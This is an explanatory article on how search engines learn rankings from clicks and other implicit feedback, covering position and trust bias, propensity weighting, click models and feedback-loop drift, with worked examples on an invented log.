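# How search engines learn from user behaviour without labels, and why their rankings drift

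## How a search engine ranks pages and what it records about its users

A web search engine takes a few typed words and returns a list of pages, with the ones it scores as most useful at the top. For a long time, engineers improved that order mainly with the help of paid raters, who read pages and graded how well each one answered a query. Users provide cheaper guidance through their behaviour. They click some results and skip others, stay on a page or quickly return to the results, or leave without clicking anything. A search engine can treat these actions as judgements of its ranking and adjust the ranking accordingly. But the ranking also influences what people click, so the results of a system that learns from clicks on its own earlier lists can shift over time in directions that no engineer chose.

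### From a query to a list of results

A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. According to Google's guide for website owners, programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Google then stores an analysis of the pages it keeps in a large database called an index. The index covers hundreds of billions of pages and other items. When a query arrives, the engine has a fraction of a second to pick the few that will fill the first screen.

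No program can study millions of pages closely in the time a search allows, so engines narrow the field in stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives typical figures. The first stage, called retrieval, cuts millions of candidates to about 1,000 with a fast method such as BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it. A light neural model cuts those to about 50. A heavier model, which reads the query and the page together, then orders the 50 in roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds. The ranker scores and orders the pages that survive retrieval. Even a good ranker cannot recover a page that retrieval missed, according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026). Users cannot recover it either, because they cannot click a page they are never shown.

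For each candidate, the ranker computes a number, f(q, d), from the query q and the document d, then sorts the candidates by that number. The number combines many signals, which are measurable facts about the query, the page or the searcher. Some signals, such as BM25, compare the page with the query. Others, such as PageRank, Google's original measure of how pages link to one another, describe the page alone. The searcher's language and location also count. The weight of each signal depends on the query. According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, a page for the general public, freshness counts more for current news than for dictionary definitions, and data on users' interactions is among the sources of signals. The display also depends on the query, so a search for "bicycle repair shops" will probably bring up local results, and one for "modern bicycle" will probably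 bring up pictures.

With hundreds of signals, nobody can set the weights by hand. Engineers instead use learning to rank, in which a program adjusts the weights until the scores reproduce examples of good orderings supplied by people or another source.

### Relevance labels and their limits

Ranking models traditionally learn from relevance labels, which are explicit judgements, usually by paid raters, of how well a page answers a query. A common scale runs from 0 for a bad match to 4 for a perfect one. Raters need training, and Google's instructions for its raters are more than 170 pages long.

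Good labels are expensive. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports that employees of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, labelled 24% more accurately than its typical crowd workers, but at eight times the cost and a hundredth of the throughput. Labels are therefore scarce relative to the traffic they have to represent. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) analyses a log from the Chinese search engine Baidu that contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions but expert labels for only 7,008 queries.

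Raters' labels are also wrong fairly often, because the rater has to guess what the searcher wanted. Somebody who types the name of a company usually wants its website. Raters who miss this will mark the website down every time, and collecting more labels from them will not correct the error. Raters are also inconsistent. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which assessors who saw a document again repeated their first label only 52% of the time. Dou, Song and colleagues (2008) observed another problem in *Are Click-through Data Adequate for Learning Web Search Rankings?*, which is that a five-grade scale loses every difference between two pages of the same grade.

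Large language models have weakened the argument that labelling is too expensive. In the Bing figures, GPT-4 labelled 28% more accurately than typical crowd workers at a twentieth of the price, and Bing has used such models, alongside expert raters, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. However, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that these models tend to grade pages higher than human assessors do.

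*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared rankers trained on user clicks with rankers trained on a language model's labels, scoring both against human labels on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. On frequent queries from the Chinese engine Sogou, the click-trained ranker scored 0.92 for its top result and the one trained on machine labels scored 0.83. On queries of medium frequency the scores were 0.68 and 0.78, and on rare queries the machine labels did better by most measures. Yu and colleagues plausibly suggest that many pages match the words of a popular query, so the pages differ mainly in authority and quality, which users respond to but a language model has trouble judging from the text.

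### What a log holds

A log is the engine's record of searches. For each search, it can include the query, the results shown and their positions, the clicks, the time before the next action, and whether the user came back to the results page after a click. Baidu's log also records whether a result scrolled off the screen. A session is the series of queries and actions one person makes while trying to meet one need, though published datasets often count each results page as a separate session.

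Behaviour recorded this way, in ordinary use, is called implicit feedback because users don't explicitly judge the results. Someone clicks, or stays on a page for forty seconds, and the engine has to infer the judgement from that. Often there is little to infer from. In the part of the Baidu log that Hager and colleagues examined, a results page showed about eight documents on average, and fewer than half of the sessions contained a click.

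### The loop, and three ways to close it

A search engine learns from implicit feedback in a loop of four steps. It shows a ranking, records what users do with it, estimates from the recorded clicks and times which pages served people well, and uses those estimates to update the ranking. It then shows the new ranking, so the next round of records comes from different lists.

Engineers can arrange the last step in three ways, and the differences will matter for drift.

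A search engine's operators can retrain its ranking model at intervals. They collect user logs over a period, train a new model on them, test it and then replace the old one. Ai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank*, call learning from stored logs offline learning. The model doesn't change between replacements, and somebody can inspect the new version before any user sees its rankings.

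Search engines can also learn from clicks without retraining the ranking model. They keep a continually updated table of click counts for each pair of query and page, and the model uses those counts as another input. The rankings can then change even though the model's weights don't. *ORCAS* (2020), a public dataset, shows what such a table looks like. It contains 18.8 million records of clicked query-page pairs from a search log, filtered to remove clicks with strong signs of a bad result, such as an immediate return to the results page. It does not record each page's position in the results or which pages appeared around it.

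The model can also learn during use, which Ai and colleagues call online learning. This needs live users at every step. In one well-known method, the program makes a small random change to the ranker's weights, shows people results from the changed version, and moves the weights in that direction if the results draw more interaction. Each step is small, but no engineer approves it first. The mathematics of the offline and online methods overlaps heavily, and Ai and colleagues found that almost all the offline algorithms they examined can run online. In practice, the methods differ in how often the ranking changes and who checks it first.

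### What counts as drift

Search results change all the time for good reasons, such as new events. A search for "earthquake" ordinarily brings up advice on preparation, but after an earthquake it should bring up news. Google noticed that during one summer of wildfires, "why is the sky orange" changed from a general question about sunsets to a question about the weather on the West Coast of the United States.

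Drift here means a change in a system's results that its own updates cause and that nobody chose. This is narrower than the usual definition in machine learning, where "drift" can mean any change in the data over time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) divides changes in the data by their source. Exogenous shifts come from outside the model, as when a population ages. Endogenous shifts come from the model's use, as when a bank predicts that a borrower will default, charges a higher rate for the risk, and so makes the default more likely. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. A search engine that learns from clicks on its own results does this, and drift may result.

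Drift is a change in rankings caused by the feedback loop itself, not by anyone's decision or by better evidence about the pages. If an engineer raises the weight on freshness and old pages sink, that isn't drift, because somebody chose it. It also isn't drift when the system's learning rule lifts a page because people really do find it more useful, since the engineers chose the rule to produce that result. Drift need not be harmful.

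An experiment can hold the search system fixed while the pages and users' needs change. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) did this with data from the French search engine Qwant. Teams trained their systems on material up to February 2023, and the organisers tested them on monthly snapshots from March to August without retraining, so the systems themselves could not drift. The separation is imperfect, because the organisers computed the correct answers from the clicks of Qwant's users, and any change in Qwant's own ranker could have altered those clicks. The opposite test, which would hold the pages and users' needs fixed while the system updates, is possible only in a simulation.

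In a live engine, changes in the world and drift can both affect the same ranking. Suppose an earthquake strikes and people click the news reports. The engine's table of click counts then moves those reports to the top, reflecting a change in the world. Two months later, people again want advice on preparation. If the reports are still at the top because pages there keep collecting clicks, the ranking has drifted.

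### Evidence that behaviour improves rankings

Engineers accept this risk because implicit feedback works. Three Microsoft researchers, Agichtein, Brill and Dumais, demonstrated this in *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (2006). They drew 3,000 queries at random from a major engine's logs, with more than 83,000 results labelled on a six-point scale. Over eight weeks they collected 12 million interactions from users who had agreed to take part. They then added this behaviour data to two rankers. One was BM25F, an extension of BM25 that also uses links, and the other was a full ranker with hundreds of signals, of the kind then in commercial use. The table gives the share of queries for which the top result was labelled "Good" or better.

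| Ranker | All test queries | Queries with recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| BM25F | 50% | 53% |
| BM25F plus behaviour | 62% | 69% |
| Full ranker | 60% | 63% |
| Full ranker plus behaviour | 63% | 69% |

The paper's headline gain of as much as 31% is the step from 53% to 69% in the right-hand column. It measures the improvement over the simpler ranker on the slightly less than half of queries that had any clicks. Over the full ranker, the gain was 10% on those queries and about 5% across all queries, which is still a lot for an engine that engineers had already tuned heavily. More strikingly, BM25F with behaviour data beat the full ranker without it (second and third rows), so the behaviour data made up for the absence of hundreds of other signals.

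Agichtein and colleagues also compared ways of using the traces. The crudest was to re-rank by click counts. If a page stands at place O in the original list and at place I by number of clicks, its new score is

w/(I + 1) + 1/(O + 1),

and a page with no clicks gets only the second term. With the weight w at 1,000, every clicked page goes above every unclicked one. This raised BM25F from 50% to 58% across all queries. Re-ranking with a fuller set of behaviour, including time on the page and departures from the usual number of clicks for a position, reached about 60%, and training the ranker on that behaviour directly gave the 62% in the table. Not every query gained. Those that BM25F already answered well tended to get worse, possibly because many of them had one obvious answer and the clicks further down came from people who wanted something else.

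These rankers still needed human labels to learn which user behaviour indicated a good page. Two years later, Dou and colleagues trained a ranker without them. They used 10,000 training queries and 46 days of clicks, and whenever one page had more clicks than another for the same query, they treated it as the better page. Their ranker beat one trained on human labels, even when both were scored against human labels. Some of that success may be due to the existing search engine, because the clicks came from results it had already put in a sensible order. Later results are more mixed. On Baidu's log, Hager and colleagues found that standard corrections for bias in clicks made models better at predicting clicks without reliably improving their rankings by experts' standards.

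### A thousand searches for one thing

A small invented log shows why the interpreting step is hard. A thousand people type the same query, each in a session with no other queries, and the engine always shows them pages A, B and C in that order.

| What the user clicked | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Only A | 400 |
| A, then B | 200 |
| Only B | 100 |
| Only C | 100 |
| Nothing | 200 |

Page A has 600 clicks, B has 300 and C has 100. Which page is best?

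Suppose a search engine lists pages A, B and C in that order in 1,000 sessions, and they receive 600, 300 and 100 clicks. A's lead doesn't prove that it is the best result, because people tend to click higher results whatever they contain, a tendency called position bias. A third of the people who clicked A went on to click B, and they may have done so because A let them down or because they wanted a second opinion. The 200 people who clicked nothing may have found their answer on the results page or given up. A table of click totals would leave out all of these details, and an engine that re-ranked the pages by those totals would keep them in the same order.

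## What clicks and skipped results reveal

Page A's lead in clicks in the invented log doesn't prove that users prefer it to page B. Someone who clicked A and left may never have seen B, and may have clicked A partly because they trusted the engine that put it first.

### Where people look before they click

Search logs don't record eye movements, so researchers have to watch people in a laboratory. Joachims, Granka and colleagues did this with Cornell University undergraduates in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). Each student used Google to answer the same ten questions. For five, students had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and for the other five, a fact, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. A camera tracked the students' eyes, and the researchers counted a result as viewed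 if the student's gaze rested on its summary, meaning the title, extract and address that Google displays.

The first phase had 34 students, and the camera produced usable recordings for 29 of them. The second phase had 22 students and 16 usable recordings. In this phase, the researchers secretly changed the order of the results for some students. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page of about ten results in reverse. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything.

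In the first phase, the students generally read from the top down. They looked at the first two results almost immediately and about equally often. They looked at later results less often, with another drop after about the sixth, where they had to scroll. They seldom looked far past the result they clicked. Before clicking the first result, they had viewed the second 57% of the time, the third 30% and the fourth 17%. Before clicking the third, they had viewed the second 83% of the time and the first 74%. So if a user clicked the first result, a search engine can infer very little from the lack of a click on the fourth.

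The students looked at the top two results about equally but clicked the first far more. They may have done so because Google had put the better result first. To check, the researchers asked judges to rank the summaries by how promising they looked, then compared the judges' rankings with the clicks in the second phase.

| Order shown | More promising summary | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
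|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Quality clearly affected students' choices, but when the second summary was better, they still chose the first more often, by 15 to 9 across both conditions. The counts are small, but the effect of order was statistically significant in each condition. Joachims and colleagues conjectured that people click top results partly because they trust the engine's judgement, and called the effect trust bias. So higher results get extra clicks for at least two reasons: more people look at them, and those who look are more likely to click. Much of the later literature uses "position bias" to mean only the first.

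On the reversed pages, the average position of a click moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, so the students noticed something wrong with the top results. They still made worse choices, as the judges' average rank for the summaries they clicked went from 2.10 to 2.45, where 1 is the most promising on the page. People seem to pick the best of the results they have looked at, so a mediocre result can get clicks among poor results that it would not get among good ones.

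### Preferring the clicked result to the skipped one

If a click means "better than the others I looked at", an engine can treat it as a comparison. Joachims and colleagues proposed preferring a clicked result to every unclicked result above it. Suppose someone clicks the first, third and fifth of seven results. Under this rule, the engine would infer that the third is better than the second, and that the fifth is better than both the second and the fourth. It would infer nothing about the sixth and seventh, which the user may not have seen. The rule also allows for trust bias, because it uses only cases in which someone passed over a higher-ranked result.

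The rule's preferences usually matched those of human judges. In the first phase, they matched on 80.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% agreement between the judges. In the second phase, they matched on 88.0% of pairs for the normal order, 79.6% for the swapped order and 83.0% for the reversed order, but these differences could be due to chance. When the judges read the pages themselves instead of the summaries, the rule matched their preferences on 78.2% of pairs, while the judges agreed with one another on 86.4%.

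Another rule, which prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one immediately below, looked even better at first. It scored 84.1% in the first phase, but fell to 70.0% on reversed pages. Its preferences always match the order on the screen, and Google's order was already good, so it would have scored 62.4% even if users had blindly clicked the top result every time. Any method that tends to confirm the existing ranking gets a similarly inflated score when researchers test it on a good engine.

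The clicked-over-skipped rule has the opposite flaw, because every preference it produces goes against the displayed order. In the invented log, the 100 people who clicked only B yield a preference for B over A, and the 100 who clicked only C yield preferences for C over both A and B. The 400 who clicked only A, and the 200 who clicked A and then B, yield none. Each comparison may be right for the person who made it, but the rule leaves out everyone who was happy with the top result. An engine that learned from these preferences alone would therefore rank the pages C, B, A, the reverse of what it showed. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, warn that ranking programs trained this way tend to reverse the displayed order unless engineers add something to prevent it.

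The students were also young, well educated and used to searching, and the researchers had removed the advertisements, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people or other screens.

### Dividing by the chance of being seen

A different approach keeps all the clicks and corrects for how likely people were to see each result. It starts from the examination model:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(judged relevant).

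In the simplest version, the first factor, called the propensity, depends only on the result's position, and the second depends only on the query and the page. If half of all users look at the second result, that position's propensity is 0.5, and a page there will get about half the clicks it would get if everyone looked.

The correction, called inverse propensity weighting, counts each click as 1 divided by the propensity of the position where it happened. To see why this works, let p be the propensity and r the probability that a user who examines the page judges it relevant. In any session, the page gets a click with probability p × r. That click counts as 1/p, and no click counts as 0, so the expected count is

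(p × r) × (1/p) + (1 − p × r) × 0 = r.

The p cancels, so the result doesn't depend on the page's position. The engine doesn't have to work out why a particular person didn't click, because the extra weight on the page's clicks makes up, on average, for the people who would have liked the page but never looked at it. This requires p to be above zero, since a page that nobody examines has no clicks to weight. The engine can fix that only by exploration, which means showing the page to some people to learn about it.

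Here is the calculation for the invented log, with two guesses about how many people look at the second result.

| Page | Clicks per session | Propensity | Estimated relevance | Estimate if B's propensity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the propensity is 0.4, B is the best page and an engine should move it to the top. At 0.5, A and B tie, and above 0.5, A is best. The right order therefore depends on the propensity, which the log doesn't record. The model also ignores that people often stop looking through the results once a page has satisfied them.

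To train a ranker, engineers put the same weights into its error measure. Placing a clicked page low increases the error, and this penalty is multiplied by 1/p, where p is the probability that a user examines the position where the click happened, so clicks in rarely examined positions count more. Because the ranker learns from the pages' features, it can learn even if every query occurs only once, which makes it useful for rare queries.

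The correction is right on average, but single estimates can be far off. If p is the share of people who look at a result and r is the share of those who then click it, the weighted count for one session has a variance of r/p − r². When r is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 if everyone looks and 2.25 if a fifth of people do, so the engine needs nine times as many sessions in the second case for the same precision. Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but slightly biased.

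Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel tested the trade-off by simulating clicks on a Yahoo dataset with human labels. With few clicks, the uncorrected ranker beat the weighted one. As clicks increased, the weighted ranker approached the quality of one trained on all the labels, while the uncorrected ranker hardly improved, because more data doesn't remove a bias. They also deliberately gave the program wrong propensities. Overstating how many people look at low positions did little harm, but understating it could do a lot, since that inflates the weight of every click there.

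### Estimating the propensities

The most direct way to find a propensity is to move a page and measure how its click rate changes. An engine swaps the first and second results in a small random share of searches, then compares the same page's click rate in the two positions. The page's relevance hasn't changed, so the ratio of the two click rates is the ratio of the two positions' propensities. Ratios are enough because multiplying every propensity by the same constant doesn't change the order of the pages.

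In the invented log, users clicked page A in 60% of sessions when it was first. If they clicked it in 24% of the swapped sessions, the second position's propensity would be 0.4 times the first's, and 30% would make it 0.5. With 100 swapped sessions and a true value of 0.4, chance could put the estimate between about 0.26 and 0.54, so an experiment that small couldn't distinguish the two values.

Swaps also give some people a worse list. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) describes random experiments as the most effective way to estimate propensities but criticizes their effect on users' searches. A less disruptive option is to use ranking changes that engines have already made. Engines often update their rankers and run A/B tests, which randomly assign searches to different versions. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*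 (2018) uses the resulting logs to find pages that different rankers put in different positions for the same query. This works if the rankers received the same mix of queries. An A/B test ensures that they did, but rankers used in different months may have received different mixes.

Engineers can also estimate position effects and relevance together. A common design, the two-tower model, has one part that scores a page from its features and another that scores its position. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a probability of a click. After training, engineers discard the position part and rank pages by the feature score.

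But the program has only the combined effect of position and relevance to learn from. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that if each page always appears in one position, the program can add any amount to the position's score, subtract it from the page's, and predict exactly the same clicks. In the invented log, propensities of 1, 0.4 and 0.2 fit perfectly and make B the best page, but propensities of 1, 1/2 and 1/6 fit just as well and make all three pages equally relevant, at 0.60. More sessions with the same fixed order wouldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

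Some movement between positions solves this. Not every page has to move, as long as one has appeared both first and second, another both second and third, and so on down the list. If the ranker scores pages by their features, very similar pages in different positions can serve the same purpose, at least approximately.

### Trust in the top results

Trust bias is a problem even when the propensities are exactly right. Suppose a fifth of the people who look at a useless top result click it anyway, but nobody clicks a useless result lower down. After weighting, a useless page would score 0.20 in first place and 0 in third, while a page that everyone finds useful would score 1 in both. Weighting only multiplies scores, so it can't reduce the 0.20 to 0 without also changing the 1.

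Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that this holds in general. If mistaken clicks were equally common among people examining any position, the weighted estimates would be too high but would still put the pages in the right order. Once the rate of mistakes varies by position, no set of weights is guaranteed to recover the order. Their solution is to write the probability of a click as

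P(click) = α × r + β,

where β is the probability of a click on a useless page in that position and α is how much that probability rises for a relevant one. The engine subtracts β from the click rate and then divides by α. In the example, β is 0.2 and α is 0.8 for the top position, so page A's estimate falls from 0.60 to (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.50. The price is that the engine now has to estimate two numbers for each position.

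### Differences between users

Some people read the whole page of results and others rarely get past the first result. An average propensity can still work if both groups search for the same things, but otherwise it gives wrong answers for particular queries. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query that only one person types. The average user looks at the second result with probability 0.4, but this person does so with probability 0.5. In the invented log, the same difference decided whether page B won or tied.

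One proposal is to average propensities over the people who issue each query, weighted by how often each person issues it. In a simulation with a million sessions, ten types of user and known propensities, a ranker trained on raw clicks scored 0.671, where 1 is a perfect order. Correcting the clicks with the usual average propensities gave 0.677, and using the proposed query-specific averages gave 0.706. A ranker trained on human labels scored 0.713.

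When the program had to estimate the propensities from the clicks, the usual correction dropped to 0.659, which was worse than using raw clicks with no correction, while the query-specific version still reached 0.700. Niu and colleagues also report that their method beat the others on a commercial engine's log of 299,417 sessions from 5,168 users. That test used 360 queries, for which the researchers produced relevance labels with help from generative AI.

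### When the old ranker was already good

Clicks can be harder to learn from when the engine already ranks pages well. If good pages are nearly always at the top, a program may attribute clicks to their position that were due to their quality. It then overestimates how much more often people look at the top, and boosts pages further down too much. In the invented log, this could produce an estimate of 0.4 for the second position instead of the true 0.5, and B would wrongly rank first.

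Several studies have found that two-tower models get worse as the old ranker that collected their clicks gets better. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke found that a strong old ranker does no damage by itself, provided that pages have moved enough in the rankings and the model describes users' behaviour correctly. If the model is wrong and its errors are related to where the old ranker put pages, the old ranker increases the bias. Describing users' behaviour correctly is hard, since the eye-tracking study had already found behaviour that a simple position model leaves out.

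Researchers have proposed partial remedies. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke reweight the training data to account for how unevenly the old ranker showed pages in each position. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) uses a technique from causal inference to remove the link between a page's features and its position while the program learns the propensities.

Another team gave up on learning them jointly, suggesting in *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) that real logs contain too many other distortions, including invalid clicks and deliberate attacks. The team instead used fixed weights based on click rates by position, which rise from 1 for the top result to 1.19 for the second, 1.44 for the third and 2.51 for the tenth. These corrections are much milder than the weights of 1, 2.5 and 5 that put B on top. Applied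 to the invented log, they would give A 0.60, B 0.36 and C 0.14, so the original order would not change.

### Tests on real searches

The first results from a live engine came from Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, who worked with a search engine for scientific articles. They ran random swaps for seven days, which gave propensities as low as about 0.12, and trained rankers on 21 days of clicks. To compare two rankers, they mixed results from both into one list and checked which ranker's results people clicked more. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranker, the weighted ranker won on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights, it won on 95 and lost on 60, with 102 ties. This is a clear gain, although it comes from only about 7,200 clicks on a specialised engine.

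Results on the Baidu log were much less favourable. In an initial test by the team that released it, four standard corrections did no better overall than raw clicks, but the test had flaws, including the use of propensities copied from a software library instead of estimated from Baidu's users. Hager and colleagues repeated the test more carefully in 2024. They estimated the propensities in four ways, using different evidence, and all four showed strong position bias. Correcting for it still made little difference to small rankers built on ready-made features, and BM25, the old word-matching formula, outperformed all of these rankers that were trained on clicks.

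They also trained language models from scratch to rank results. The table gives the models' scores against expert labels, where higher is better and a random order gets about 6.7. A "pointwise" model learns to predict clicks on each result separately, and a "listwise" model learns from all the results on a page together.

| Correction | Pointwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.25 | 8.48 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 6.30 | 7.45 |
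| Joint estimation of position and relevance | 7.46 | 7.80 |

Switching from pointwise to listwise training helped more than any correction did. Inverse propensity weighting made both kinds of model worse, and the best model used no correction.

Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. The clicks came from the top ten results, but the experts had also labelled pages from much further down, and only 12.7% of the experts' queries appeared in the training data. Baidu's ranker was already strong. People may also behave in more complicated ways than the examination model allows, or want different pages from the ones experts prefer. If the last explanation is right, the corrections may have improved results for users without improving scores on the experts' labels. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

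A newer method, from *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, 2026), has done much better on Baidu's data without using propensities. It first trains a program to predict each page's position in the old ranking from the page's features. The difference between the predicted and actual positions is the part of the ranking that the features don't explain. The method then trains the new ranker on clicks, adding the products of this difference and each feature as extra inputs. These inputs absorb the effect of position during training, and the engine sets them to zero when it ranks pages for users.

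The method, which economists call a control function, requires the unexplained part of the ranking to vary more for some kinds of page or query than for others. The researchers confirmed that it does on three benchmark datasets. The method also requires the features to be unrelated to whatever else drives clicks, which the researchers argue for but can't test directly.

On simulated clicks for the Yahoo data, the method raised a tree-based ranker's score from 0.786 to 0.801, closing about half the gap to a ranker trained on human labels, which scored 0.817. On Baidu's real clicks, it raised a neural ranker's score from 0.415 to 0.553 and a tree-based ranker's from 0.454 to 0.525. An older joint-estimation method also did well on the Baidu clicks, scoring 0.532.

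These gains are hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where the same older method brought at most small improvements. One likely reason is that Islam and colleagues used human labels to choose the settings for every method in their Baidu test, whereas Hager and colleagues used the experts' labels only for the final scoring. An engine that learns only from behaviour has no such labels to tune with. Islam and colleagues also offer a way to tune on corrected clicks, which worked well in their simulations. Testing that version on real logs would tell us more about learning without labels.

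Without labels, an operator also has trouble telling whether a correction has worked. Gong, Ai and colleagues write in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) that existing methods do not measure the bias they leave behind. Their method estimates how much information about position and other sources of bias still leaks into the relevance scores, and penalises the ranker for that leakage during training. They report less leakage and better rankings on standard benchmarks.

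## Reading the page where a search ends

People click a result before reading the page, so a click shows at best how promising the result looked. To judge the page itself, a search engine can use what the person does next. Someone who stops searching after a click has probably found what they wanted, while someone who comes straight back and clicks another result probably hasn't. In the invented log, everyone who clicked B or C stopped there, but of the 600 people who clicked A, 400 stopped and 200 went on to B. This counts against A, even though it has the most clicks.

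### After the click

Engineers have built several signals on this idea. The simplest is the last click, the final result someone clicks in a session. Others use dwell time, which is how long the person stays away from the results page after a click. A long absence is called a long click, while a return within seconds is called a short click and suggests the page didn't have what they wanted.

An engine usually measures dwell time by noting when someone clicks a result and when they return to the results page. The last click is the most likely to mean success, but it has no recorded duration because the person never returns.

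The clicked page may also be only the start of the visit. White and Singla (2011), in *Finding Our Way on the Web*, note that searchers usually have to click a result and then follow links beyond it to get what they need. The page where they finish, called the destination, may be on a different website from the result they clicked. A search engine's own log doesn't record the destination, so the engine's operator needs software in the user's browser to see it.

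### Where people end up

Microsoft's Windows Live Toolbar included such software, and some users had agreed to let it record the pages they visited. *Studying the Use of Popular Destinations to Enhance Web Search Interaction* (White, Bilenko and Cucerzan, 2007) used five months of these records, from hundreds of thousands of users, to find the websites where people with similar queries tended to finish.

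The researchers first had to decide when a search was over. White, Bilenko and colleagues (2008) give the rules in a related patent application, *Using search trails to provide enhanced search interaction*. A trail starts with a query and continues through the pages a person reaches by clicking links. It ends when they check their email, type in a new address, open a bookmark, close the window, or leave a page idle for more than 30 minutes. A new query also ends a "query trail", but not a "session trail", which can include several queries.

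People typically went about five steps beyond the results page. They visited two websites on an average query trail and just over four on a session trail. *Microsoft Tracking Search and Browsing Behavior to Find Authoritative Pages* quotes a later article, *Leveraging Popular Destinations to Enhance Web Search Interaction*, which reports that people also spent more time on the last site of a query trail than on all the earlier sites combined. This fits the idea that people stop where they find something useful.

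Hearst (2009), in *Query Reformulation*, describes how the researchers then tested destinations as a search aid. Thirty-six people each did two tasks with definite answers, such as finding three Paris hotels with a spa, and two open-ended ones, such as planning a holiday on Italy's west coast. They used four systems: an ordinary search engine, one that also suggested related queries, and two that suggested popular destinations, one from query trails and one from session trails.

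For the open-ended tasks, people rated destinations from query trails highest and used those suggestions 35.2% of the time, but they took about as long as with the other systems. For the tasks with definite answers, they preferred the suggested queries. Destinations from session trails were sometimes very good but inconsistent, perhaps because someone who has entered several queries may have moved on to a different need. The study was small and tested destinations as shortcuts beside the results, so we can't tell from it how well they would work for ranking.

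Bilenko and White tested the records for ranking in *Mining the Search Trails of Surfing Crowds* (2008). They treated each visit to a page during a trail as an endorsement of that page for the query that began the trail, and used the endorsements to find good websites for new queries. Adding the endorsements to a ranker made it more accurate. Training on whole trails also worked better than training on result clicks alone or destinations alone, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *Search trails and relevance* (2008). So the pages people visit along the way are informative, as well as the page where the search ends. Some of these intermediate pages are hubs that people keep returning to as they explore the links.

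### The cascade model

Most engines have to manage with clicks on the results page. To get more out of them, researchers build click models, which are probabilistic accounts of how people examine results, click and stop. The cascade model is one of the simplest. It assumes that people read from the top, click the first result that looks relevant, and never come back. If r is the probability that a page looks relevant to someone who examines it, then

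P(click on C) = (1 − r for A) × (1 − r for B) × (r for C),

because the person must first pass over A and B.

Unlike the position-based models, the cascade model accounts for competition between results. The better the first two results are, the fewer people will reach the third. But the model can't explain a session with two clicks, or with none, so it can use only the 600 sessions in the invented log with exactly one click. A was examined in all 600 and got 400 clicks, which gives 0.67. B got 100 clicks from the 200 people who passed over A, or 0.50, and C got clicks from all of the remaining 100, or 1.00. These estimates leave out the 200 people who clicked A, then clicked B and stopped, although they are the best evidence that B is better than A.

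### Attraction and satisfaction

Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, extended the cascade to allow several clicks. Their model, which they developed at Yahoo, separates how attractive a result looks from how satisfying its page turns out to be. A person starts at the top and does the following at each result:

1. They click with probability a, the result's attractiveness.
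2. If they click, the page satisfies them with probability s, and they stop.
3. If they didn't click, or the page didn't satisfy them, they look at the next result with probability γ and give up otherwise.

The model uses the same value of perseverance, γ (gamma), for everyone. Chapelle and Zhang define a page's relevance as the probability that someone who examines the result is satisfied, which is a × s. A page with a misleading title might have a = 0.9 and s = 0.2, for a relevance of 0.18, while a good page with a dull title might have a = 0.4 and s = 0.9, for a relevance of 0.36. An engine that counted only clicks would rank the misleading page higher.

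The log doesn't record who was satisfied or how far down the page people looked. The program therefore starts with guesses for a and s, and uses them to calculate how likely each person was to have examined each result and been satisfied with it. It then recalculates a and s from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

The calculation becomes much easier if γ is 1, meaning that nobody gives up. Chapelle and Zhang then assume that the last click satisfied the searcher, who looked at nothing below it, so a program only has to count. A result counts as examined in every session where it stood at or above the last click. Its attractiveness is its clicks divided by its examinations, and its satisfaction is its last clicks divided by its clicks. Here are the counts for the 800 sessions in the invented log that contain a click.

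| Page | Examined | Clicked | Clicked last | a | s | Relevance (a × s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 600 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | 400 | 300 | 300 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

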